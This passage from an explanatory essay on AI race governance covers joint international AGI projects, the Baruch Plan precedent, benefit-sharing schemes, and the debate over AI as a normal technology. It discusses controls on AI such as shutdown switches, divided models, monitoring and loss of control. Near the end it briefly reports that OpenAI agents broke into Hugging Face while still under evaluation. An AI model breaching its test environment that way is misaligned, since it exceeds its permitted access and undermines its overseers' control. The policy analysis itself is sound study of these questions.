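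The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the ban, whether or not they joined. The project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies, though companies could not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders.

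The second condition appears in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty attached to it. Without that condition, the United States could make even the major decisions by itself if companies bought all the shares on offer and the votes attached to those shares lapsed. It would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%.

The United States could also block any enforcement measure against itself, because the draft treaty classes enforcement as a major decision and the country would hold 52% of the votes. Forethought relies instead on physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If engineers could make it work, the project would also encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run them unless two-thirds of the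 founders agreed. These safeguards would have to work if an American president decided to take over, and that would be hard to test in advance.

### A joint project as the end of a moratorium

A joint project could also follow a ban on AI development rather than start alongside one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the signatories of such a ban should relax it. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. One condition for raising the cap, which he takes from an earlier proposal, is the "creation of a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

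A joint project is attractive because competing companies say they would spend more time on safety if they could do so without falling behind. A single project could choose its own pace while the limit still applied to everyone else. States could also easily tell whether the condition had been met, since they would only have to check whether the project existed. It would be harder to tell whether the project had made AI safe, and Finke rates the condition as only moderately accurate on that point. The condition also scores badly on precedent and on national sovereignty, because the project could become more powerful than any one of the states that created it, and few governments would normally choose to create such a body. If the treaty named a country that had to take part, that country could keep the whole moratorium in force by staying out.

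Finke does not recommend this condition himself. He would give a new organisation five years to work out when AI development could safely resume, and let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. He also pessimistically assumes that states would have no technical means of shutting down one another's AI, so fear of losing their reputation would be the main deterrent to cheating.

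| Design | Who joins | Who holds the models | Who decides | What stops a second project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Leading researchers and engineers | Mainly the companies | Left open | Nothing |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | The collaborative or its contractors | Left open | Nothing, though access could reward restraint |
| MAGIC | Any state | One secure facility | Left open | Computing limit, mutual checks and chip controls |
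| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others that buy shares | The project, with each founder holding a part | Votes by shareholding, 52% of them American | Computing limit, trade sanctions and shutdown switches |
| Project after a moratorium | Left open | The project | Left open | The moratorium, which rests mainly on reputation |

### What CERN never had to do

A joint project to build superintelligence would have to forbid competing projects and keep its most important results secret. CERN has had to do neither. American physicists ran a competing collider near Chicago until 2011, and the worst they could do to CERN was make a discovery first. CERN's results had little military value, so its members lost nothing by publishing them.

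Hausenloy and colleagues accept this. They worry that publishing even safety research could be dangerous, because a method that made a small model as capable as a large one could make the large one far more capable. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. They do cite CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, as projects that control a technology by concentrating the resources for it in one place. But ITER's 35 nations don't need to enforce a monopoly, because the machine is too expensive and complicated for any one of them to copy. By contrast, a specialist quoted by Hausenloy and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 30 organisations could gather enough computing power to train a leading AI model.

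The comparison with CERN still supports the shared safety laboratory quite well, provided the laboratory sticks to work that members can safely publish. Politics can disrupt even this kind of cooperation. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War but ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a single developer dates from 1946, when the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international monopoly. A committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted the original scheme. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could continue safer work, such as medical research. Inspection would be fairly simple, because any national plant of the forbidden kind would break the rules, whatever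 its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no state could block with a Security Council veto. The United States would share its knowledge, stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only in stages, once the controls were working.

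Five days later the Soviet Union proposed nearly the reverse. All states would first renounce and destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, and settle the controls afterwards. The veto would remain. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

Moscow had good reasons to refuse. It would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Countries friendly to Washington would have outvoted the Soviet Union in the authority, where it would have had no veto. Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he may not have wanted any agreement that would stop it. Soviet scientists tested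 their first bomb four years later.

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), conclude that a dangerous new technology can lead to broad support for radical schemes of international control, but that some of that support may be weak or cynical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that an AI monopoly would face some of the same obstacles.

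One obstacle is deciding which side gives things up first. A state that is behind will not want to stop while the leader keeps what it has, and the leader will not want to hand over its advantage before it can verify that the other side has stopped. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would have a smaller lead to give up than it did in 1946, but it might also be less confident that it could do so safely.

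The Intelsat plan for AGI also differs from Baruch's plan on voting. Baruch wanted to prevent any great power from vetoing its own punishment, but the Intelsat plan would give the United States, and no other country, that veto. Chinese officials could easily notice the difference.

Fast takeoff makes the seizure of a shared facility a worse problem than it was in 1946. Oppenheimer's committee thought a country that seized the nuclear plants on its territory would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, which would give other countries time to respond. A government that seized a data centre containing a working superintelligence might be able to use it the same day. The whole design therefore depends uncomfortably heavily on shutdown switches and divided models, which are meant to make up for the lost year of warning.

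### The space race

In her book *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, who used to lead policy work at DeepMind, looks to a different Cold War precedent, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it while they were competing to reach the Moon. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to territory in space. The two governments agreed beforehand on some things that the winner could not take, without having to build a rocket together or stop racing.

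The Outer Space Treaty asks much less of rivals than a joint project does. For AI, every leading state might promise never to use superintelligence to disarm another or overthrow its government. But landing on the Moon gave the United States prestige and no power over the Soviet Union, which could still have answered a breach of the treaty. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise without fear of retaliation. The comparison therefore works better for people who expect AI to bring prestige and profit than for those who expect a fast takeoff. It can also be used to support the opposite message, as when officials in the Trump administration compared AI with the space race to argue that America must win.

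Intelsat began as a move in that race. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides what the United States could do to win. They recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system. Washington shared the satellites with its allies partly because it hoped to win over developing countries before they turned communist, and imposing an American network would have undermined that effort. It kept the negotiations out of the United Nations because it feared Moscow would delay them there. The Soviet Union launched a much smaller system of its own in 1971.

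### When only allies take part

Intelsat shows that a leading country may voluntarily share control of an important technology, but also that a joint project can easily become one side's entry in a race.

Forethought's plan for AGI has this problem. It invites China to join but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse to let it be one. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. But even if China bought every share on offer, it would have 23% of the votes, too few to block a major decision. China would also have to stop training its most advanced models, trust a project with an American majority, and accept that half the data centres were on American soil. If it refused, members would cut it off from all trade in AI, and perhaps from advanced chips.

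The plan also has to appeal to Washington, and Forethought argues that it would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly largely under US control. To stay well ahead of outsiders, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought admits that these runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it. This argument is very close to Aschenbrenner's case for a large American lead, and the plan would give China the same reason to catch up.

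One advantage of the plan is that it would restrain the United States more than a purely national project would. Britain or Japan could object to a reckless deployment, and the rest of the world would probably find an AI that took instructions from nine governments less alarming than one that obeyed a single president. Countries outside the project would also get some of the profits and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought thinks a worldwide project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible, partly because the Security Council could deadlock. If that is right, the version that is easier to set up would do less to end the race between the United States and China.

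### One project, too much power

A joint project that succeeds may create a new danger. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having intended it.

Supporters can reply that competition is also dangerous. Suppose three developers each ran an independent 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence. The chance that at least one of them failed would be about 27%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer, and no competitor would hurry it. But rivals can also restrain one another from abusing their power, which nobody outside a successful monopoly could do. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably try more ideas, so centralization could also slow safety research.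 They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be harder to secure.

Forethought answers that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them. Each member would fear the others and demand safeguards, and a would-be dictator in one country would have to get past several leaders who did not share the ambition. The major decisions would include limits on the AI's instructions, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. Members would replace the founding treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

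The same safeguards could be built into a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the United States government has taken over AGI development. She recommends a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop a new training run, separate teams to audit the project and estimate its risks, and protected channels for staff to report problems. She also wants both senior leaders and technical staff to be able to trigger an emergency pause. An international project would need these safeguards too, because shutdown switches in nine capitals are little use if the engineers who notice a problem can't report it.

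Another note in Forethought's series argues that an international project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. This would centralize less power in the project and give companies less reason to oppose it, because they could keep competing to build most kinds of AI. Forethought is unsure whether developers could separate the capabilities so neatly. An AI that is very good at programming and mathematics will probably be good at AI research too.

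### Whether it could start in time

CERN is a poor model for a joint AI project that has to move quickly. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008. Intelsat was much quicker. In August 1962, Congress passed the law that made it possible, and the partners signed their first agreement in August 1964. According to Forethought, this was possible because the United States wanted a quick success, only a few parties negotiated, and everyone agreed to postpone the hardest questions. The permanent agreement took another four years, from 1969 to 1973, and reduced the American share of the vote to at most 40%.

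Two years could still be too long. If American models are seven months ahead, the leader could change several times before diplomats finished negotiating. A fast takeoff could be over before they agreed on an agenda. Forethought has therefore also proposed a convention that would start automatically when AI reached certain capability levels. The United States would pause its most advanced development for one month and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft them, and the United States would have to keep to the pause despite suspicions that somebody else was using it to catch up.

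Governments would find it easier to agree on a joint project before anyone was close to winning, when each could still imagine itself as the loser. But governments that don't expect an intelligence explosion have little reason to give up control of a valuable industry. Forethought thinks that leaders in Washington are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and that they would be readier to create a joint project if they took an intelligence explosion seriously, so it suggests making them more aware of the possibility. It reasons that allies who feared being left powerless would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, or worse, if the United States went ahead alone. But the same warning could persuade Washington to secure its own supply of chips and hurry. Washington's response depends largely on whether leaders hear about the joint project at the same time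 as the danger.

Governments have so far shown little interest in a single developer. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. China has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but not a joint laboratory to build AGI. Finke wrote in July 2026 that even efforts to reach an agreement limiting AI were at a very early stage. The European Commission has gone further than most. It has a fund for data centres, and in November 2025 it launched a pilot that pools computing power, data and researchers to use AI in science. Both are meant to make Europe more competitive.

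## Promises to share the benefits

A state can gain from advanced AI without building it. Benefit sharing means committing to give other states or people access to advanced AI or to the income from it. If the proceeds were large enough and the first country to succeed shared them, the others might find second place tolerable. Benefit sharing requires less of governments than a joint laboratory does, since the leader gives up only part of its gains and can keep control of the technology. But countries that rely on a rival to share need to trust that it will continue to do so.

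### Why abundance might make states less greedy

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler looked for futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer. He named them after Pareto improvements, the economists' term for changes that leave someone better off and nobody worse off. When two states divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. Drexler argued that AI could automate production enough to multiply the stock many times over. If it grew a thousandfold, a state would gain far more from getting a reasonable share of the larger stock than from increasing that share to a huge one.

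The argument depends on diminishing returns to wealth. Economists often model these with a logarithm, so that every doubling of wealth brings the same benefit, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose two states each own half the world's resources, and each scores an outcome by the natural logarithm of how many times richer it becomes, so no change scores 0. They can split a larger total equally, or one can try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the conflict destroys the gains and leaves that state as rich as it is today.

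| Growth of the total | Equal split | State takes 90% | State is left with 10% | Chance of success needed to justify an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 41% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 92% |
| 1,000-fold, rank has weight 1 | 6.91 | 9.69 | 3.10 | 71% |
| 1,000-fold, rank has weight 3 | 6.91 | 14.09 | −1.29 | 49% |

With 50% growth, taking 90% of the total gives a state more than twice the gain it would get from an equal split, and the other state loses most of what it had. With thousandfold growth, taking 90% adds less than a tenth to the gain from an equal split, so a state should try it only if it is almost certain to succeed. The state left with 10% is still 200 times richer than today. The winner's advantage (W), measured from today's position, is then about 0.29. In the earlier worked example, that is low enough for mutual restraint to be stable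 even if neither side fears a catastrophe.

On a logarithmic scale, however, taking 90% instead of half adds 0.59 regardless of the total. A state certain of success would therefore be as greedy as before, and only the risk of losing everything would restrain it. Drexler admits this in a footnote to a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, but replies that real people are less greedy than the logarithm implies. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million.

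The argument also depends on a single decision that covers the whole increase. At 3.5% a year, roughly the usual growth rate of the world economy, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, and governments quarrel over many small gains along the way. A fast takeoff could bring the whole increase within one government's planning horizon. This framing is therefore unusual because people can use it to present very rapid change as a reason to share.

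### Rank and security

States may also care how they compare with their rivals. The last two rows of the table account for this by adding to the score the logarithm of the ratio of a state's wealth to its rival's, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 1, an attempt to take 90% becomes worthwhile at a 71% chance of success. With a weight of 3, a state left with 10% would consider itself worse off than it is today, even though it would be 200 times richer.

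Drexler accepts that people's concern with rank limits the argument, but thinks abundance would help a little, because everyone could have a high standard of living even if inequality were wide. In his 2018 talk, he gives the example of a world where billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He calls the desire for power over others a harder problem.

Security may be the hardest part. A rival with nine times the resources could build nine times as many weapons, so a government might demand an equal share out of fear rather than greed. Drexler thinks defences could become strong enough that one state's wealth need not threaten another, but he doesn't argue for this in his article. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that AI might largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, but adds that analysts since Thucydides have blamed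 wars on uneven growth and the shifts in power that follow. Growth that reached one country first could therefore make war more likely, even if everyone eventually had plenty.

### The Windfall Clause

Drexler's argument shows why the winner might lose little by sharing, but not who would pay whom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. The amount would depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

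| Part of a company's annual profits, as a share of gross world product | Portion given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profits.

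O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign while such profits are still unlikely, because the promise then costs little. They calculate that a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 should value the whole obligation at about $650 million today, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They think American law would allow the promise, since courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time. Stock options similarly cost a company little when it grants them but sometimes cost billions later.

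Unlike most taxes, the clause could send money abroad, which O'Keefe and colleagues hope would reduce international competition for the benefits. In their example, it would pay out $488 billion a year, or about $49 for each of 10 billion people, which is too little to make a great power accept coming second. But the payments rise steeply with profits. A company whose profits equalled half of gross world product would owe about 44% of them, so the clause would pay most if the winner took nearly everything.

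### Sharing between states

A company's promise can't reassure a foreign government that fears another government, so other proposals involve states directly. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting weapons. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other members, and deny chips and cloud computing to states that refused to join or broke the rules. Sharing would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

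The allies could make this threat because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Recipients could choose among cash, cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, and computing capacity to run them. O'Keefe wants these countries to help design the scheme from the start, partly because many in the Global South think the nuclear version delivered less than it promised. He leaves open whether China could join. If it couldn't, Chips for Peace would exclude the country most likely to race from the shared benefits.

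*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the reasons for sharing into three groups. Some supporters want faster growth in poorer countries, and others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. Governments with leading AI companies may want allies, customers or support for safety rules. These aims can conflict, because a government that uses AI to win influence may prefer its partners to stay dependent.

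A state can share resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or income. The choice affects how easily the state could reverse its decision later, and what could go wrong if the recipient changed its mind.

| What a state shares | Can it withdraw the benefit? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Remote computing power | Yes | The recipient trains a dangerous model |
| Chips | Hardly, once delivered | The recipient leaves the agreement and keeps them |
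| Access to a model over the internet | Yes, at any time | Misuse, which the provider can partly monitor |
| A copy of the model itself | No | Misuse that nobody can monitor |
| Income | Future payments only | The recipient spends it on its own race |

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A state shares power when it gives others something that changes the balance of power between them, such as a copy of its best model or a veto over how the model is used. He suspects that China would not halt its most advanced AI work in exchange for benefits alone, because the United States could later keep the technology to itself and leave China with little in return.

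### Buying a stake in the leader

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting foreigners own part of the companies that build AGI. Individuals and governments around the world, including strategic rivals, could buy shares and receive profits and voting rights. Any one country's stake might be capped at 20%, for example, and shares with extra votes could go to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company, and the company would place some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

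Bostrom compares this with an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He roughly estimates that the world's shareholdings, though very unequally distributed, would still be less unequal than that. Wealthy and powerful people in rival countries would also have a personal interest in the company's success. Bostrom doubts that a nervous government would be comforted by the prospect of a tiny share of whole galaxies, even if someone who expected AI to open them up might think that enough for anyone. A visible stake in a company might seem more real to such a government.

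The model could start quickly because much of it already exists. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He also says today's level of foreign shareholding is certainly not enough to make America's rivals give up their own programmes. More foreign shareholding might make them hurry a little less, or encourage them to rely on the shared company if a race began to look extremely dangerous.

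### What companies and governments have adopted

As of late 2026, no leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, and Chips for Peace still seems to be a proposal. Companies have made looser promises. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Neither commits the company to a particular payment.

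OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. When it restructured in 2025, with large profits in prospect but not yet made, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares. The nonprofit may do well from this if OpenAI is merely very successful, but if profits became astronomical, it would receive about a quarter of them instead of nearly everything above the cap.

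Governments have shared AI on a modest scale. Dennis and colleagues note that "shared benefits" is one of three principles in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which promises infrastructure and AI products to poorer countries. An American partnership pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access in developing countries. Both powers can use such help to recruit supporters, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that their rivalry strongly influences how the benefits spread. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) openly recommended this approach. It advised the United States to offer other countries useful AI applications so that fewer of them would want their own computing power for frontier AI. It also advised working with Gulf states on data centres while making sure they did not overtake the United States.

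Open Global Investment is the closest of the proposals to existing practice, since anyone with access to American stock markets can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. But Bostrom notes that founders keep control of both companies, and that an American government committee can block foreign investors from buying significant stakes in sensitive firms. The committee would probably block a Chinese state fund from buying a large stake in an AGI developer.

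### The commitment problem

All of these schemes require the leader to keep sharing after it has won. Governments usually keep burdensome promises because other states could otherwise retaliate, stop trading with them or refuse to trust them again. Justen points out that advanced AI might give a state with a decisive strategic advantage new weapons, enormous wealth and even immunity to nuclear attack. Such a state would have little to fear from breaking nearly all of its commitments. A promise to share is therefore least credible when the leader gains this kind of advantage, which is also the outcome its rivals fear most.

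This can happen even if the leader's current officials sincerely intend to share, because they can't bind the officials who will hold power after an intelligence explosion. Justen adds that other states may refuse an agreement they would otherwise want if they think the United States could soon break its word without consequences, even if they are wrong about the technology.

In the thousandfold example, suppose the leader promises its rival 10% of the total, and the rival would keep only what it has today if the leader broke that promise. The rival would have to be at least about 86% sure of receiving its share for the winner's advantage to be small enough that mutual restraint would be stable without any fear of catastrophe. If the leader might also disarm the rival or overthrow its government, the rival would need to be even more certain.

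The same doubt can lead to war. James Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war explains how a state can attack a rising rival because the rival can't commit to not exploiting its future strength. *Against racing to AGI* applies this reasoning to AI and finds preventive war especially plausible if a country will not or cannot credibly promise in advance not to dominate others.

### Remedies under a fast takeoff

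The simplest remedy is to share before anyone has the advantage. A recipient doesn't have to trust a donor to send money it has already received, and Justen thinks that small promises kept now would make larger ones more believable later. But a record of paying millions is weak evidence that a state will pay trillions. Justen also suggests reversible steps. For example, China might halt its most advanced work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. Such steps work well if AI progresses slowly. In a fast takeoff, a country that took three months to notice the cheating could be years behind, and restarting would do little to help it.

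Penalties agreed in advance have a similar problem. States could deposit money with a neutral party, which would give a cheater's deposit to the victim. But the deposits would have to come out of today's economy. If the leading state expected to become a thousand times richer, it would hardly notice losing even the largest deposit it could make.

Putting data centres in other countries gives those countries something to seize. Bostrom adds that several governments might jointly hold the means to disable the hardware remotely. Both measures could deter a leader from breaking its promise while it still needed the foreign machines. During a fast takeoff, however, it might need them for only a few more weeks, and it could bring its models home first, since they are much easier to move than data centres. Foreign data centres would be a better safeguard if they held most of the project's computing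 power, but the government of the country hosting the project would be reluctant to allow that.

Ownership rights are older and better tested than any agreement about AI, and Bostrom expects influential shareholders to defend them. American pension funds and billionaires would resist a general expropriation, but they would have less reason to object if their government took only the shares of a hostile foreign state. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Chinese officials will have noticed. Bostrom also thinks regulation would be too slow in a fast takeoff, so the company and its government might have to work unusually closely together. That would weaken the protection a foreign investor gets from the company's independence.

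Inspectors could also check whether a state was training forbidden systems and whether it was delivering the access it had promised, possibly using devices built into the chips. O'Keefe warns that nobody yet knows how well such devices would withstand a well-resourced adversary, and that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Inspection can only reveal a breach, and somebody still has to be able to punish it. It is therefore most useful early on, when inspectors can show that no state is close to a decisive advantage.

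Justen suggests that the United States could commit to building AI that refuses commands threatening other states. This is the only proposed remedy that would still bind a state after it had won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes more generally that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. To rely on Justen's proposal, other governments would need to confirm that the AI would refuse such commands and that nobody could retrain it to obey them. Researchers often can't tell why today's systems behave as they do, so this remedy may become available only after states have had to decide whether to race.

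Benefit sharing therefore works better as a way to prevent any state from gaining a decisive advantage than as compensation after one has. If every major state has capable AI and a secure deterrent, the leader has to keep its promises for the same reasons states usually do. But reaching that point requires the leader to share power, and it may fear how the others would use it.

### Dangerous capabilities

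Sharing AI can spread the abilities an agreement is meant to restrict. Justen mentions that Atoms for Peace may have contributed to nuclear proliferation. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. O'Keefe warns that a recipient of AI chips or a model copy could likewise leave the agreement and keep what it was given.

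Sharing can also worsen a race even if no one cheats. Dennis and colleagues note that a trailing state may decide to compete, when it would otherwise have stayed out, if shared technology brings it closer to the leader. This is consistent with the result for weak laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

One reply is that states can choose safer things to share. A leader could offer medical AI instead of a general-purpose model, or a general-purpose model one to three generations old. It could provide access over the internet, monitor requests and block dangerous ones. It could also share information that helps everyone, as the United States does when it gives other governments, including China's, data for avoiding satellite collisions. These measures are good ways to help countries that have no prospect of winning a race. They would do less for a great power, because the leader could cut off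 that power's access to a model at any time. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around such a benefit could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received it.

Cash avoids much of this problem because it carries no dangerous knowledge and nobody can switch it off once it has arrived. But a government that fears domination wants security more than income, and might spend the cash on AI chips.

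### A larger prize

Describing thousandfold growth to make second place attractive also makes first place more attractive. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a 90% share is worth 0.99 if the total grows by half and 7.50 if it grows a thousandfold. A listener who believes in the growth but not in the promise to share will think winning is more than seven times as valuable as before and losing is just as bad.

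Justen also worries that generous offers could signal that Washington regards AI as the decisive technology of the future, which might lead other states to speed up. He adds that a state expecting benefits in return for slowing down could accelerate first to have more to bargain with. He admits that using benefits to secure an American lead could focus attention too much on who wins.

Drexler could answer that a larger total also gives both sides more to lose. A state that expects to be 200 times richer even in second place has a strong reason not to risk a war or a loss of control that would destroy the gains. That is a good answer if the state trusts the promise to share. A speaker who uses this framing should therefore describe the sharing arrangement before the riches, and in at least as much detail.

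Even if governments fully trusted each other to share the benefits, they would still have one reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* recognizes that if safe AGI would cure diseases and greatly increase prosperity, people have a reason to want it sooner, all else being equal. Two governments that had agreed to share everything might no longer care which finished first, but both might still want to finish quickly.

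## Describing AI as a normal technology

If AI were a normal technology, governments would have less reason to hurry towards its benefits. Those benefits would arrive over decades, as people found uses for AI and rearranged their work around it, rather than through any single invention.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and that institutions will shape its effects as much as engineers do. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter at least as much.

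### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often conflate. Methods are techniques, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Applications are the products that companies build with those techniques. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use those products. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan added a last and slowest stage, adaptation, in which organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started even among software engineers, who adopted AI early.

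"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric factory as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners had swapped steam power for electric power and left everything else in place. The gains came when they laid out their factories around the production line, which also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently.

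AI faces similar obstacles. When mistakes could do serious harm, people test a new system slowly and sometimes find that it doesn't work. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AI also gains experience slowly in the physical world. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, took hours to surpass every human by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradually harder driving. And AI can't read the large part of an organisation's knowledge that employees have never written down.

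Counting users can hide how little they use a product. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

None of this requires slow progress in the laboratory. Suppose a new method takes five years to develop, products based on it take two, early adoption takes three and adaptation takes 20, for a total of 30 years. If AI made the first stage ten times faster, the whole process would still take 25 and a half years. It would be much shorter only if AI sped up the later stages too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't speed up those stages by redesigning itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the system, in regulation, habit and the difficulty of getting many people to change at once.

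### Why they reject superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea because they don't think intelligence is a single scale for ranking species and machines. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people get mostly from tools. Modern humans would have seemed superintelligent to their distant ancestors, even though the two are biologically similar. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI and people who use AI.

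In chess, a person assisted by a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few important tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which AI persuaded people to give to charity would be weak evidence against the second prediction, since people often give willingly.

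"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's capabilities will keep growing, perhaps without limit. It proposes preventing loss of control by limiting the power people give AI, through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. It also predicts that ordinary caution will help, because a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail in a minor job long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

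*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including slow diffusion, the speed limits on progress and the dismissal of superintelligence. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argued that evolution on the African savannah never rewarded accurate election forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was about trained teams with good tools, not unaided brains, and that some of the error in any forecast comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove.

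That is a reasonable answer about elections, but it doesn't settle whether AI research is more like forecasting or more like chess, and fast takeoff depends on which it resembles. If AI systems did research much faster than their supervisors could follow, "people with AI" might come to mean people who approve whatever the AI suggests.

The guide also claims that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Better control of test environments might have prevented this, which fits the guide's general approach, but a company can evidently cause harm with a system before releasing it.

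### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

If AI is a normal technology, governments should mostly prepare to absorb harm, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. The main alternative is non-proliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on releasing models that anyone can run.

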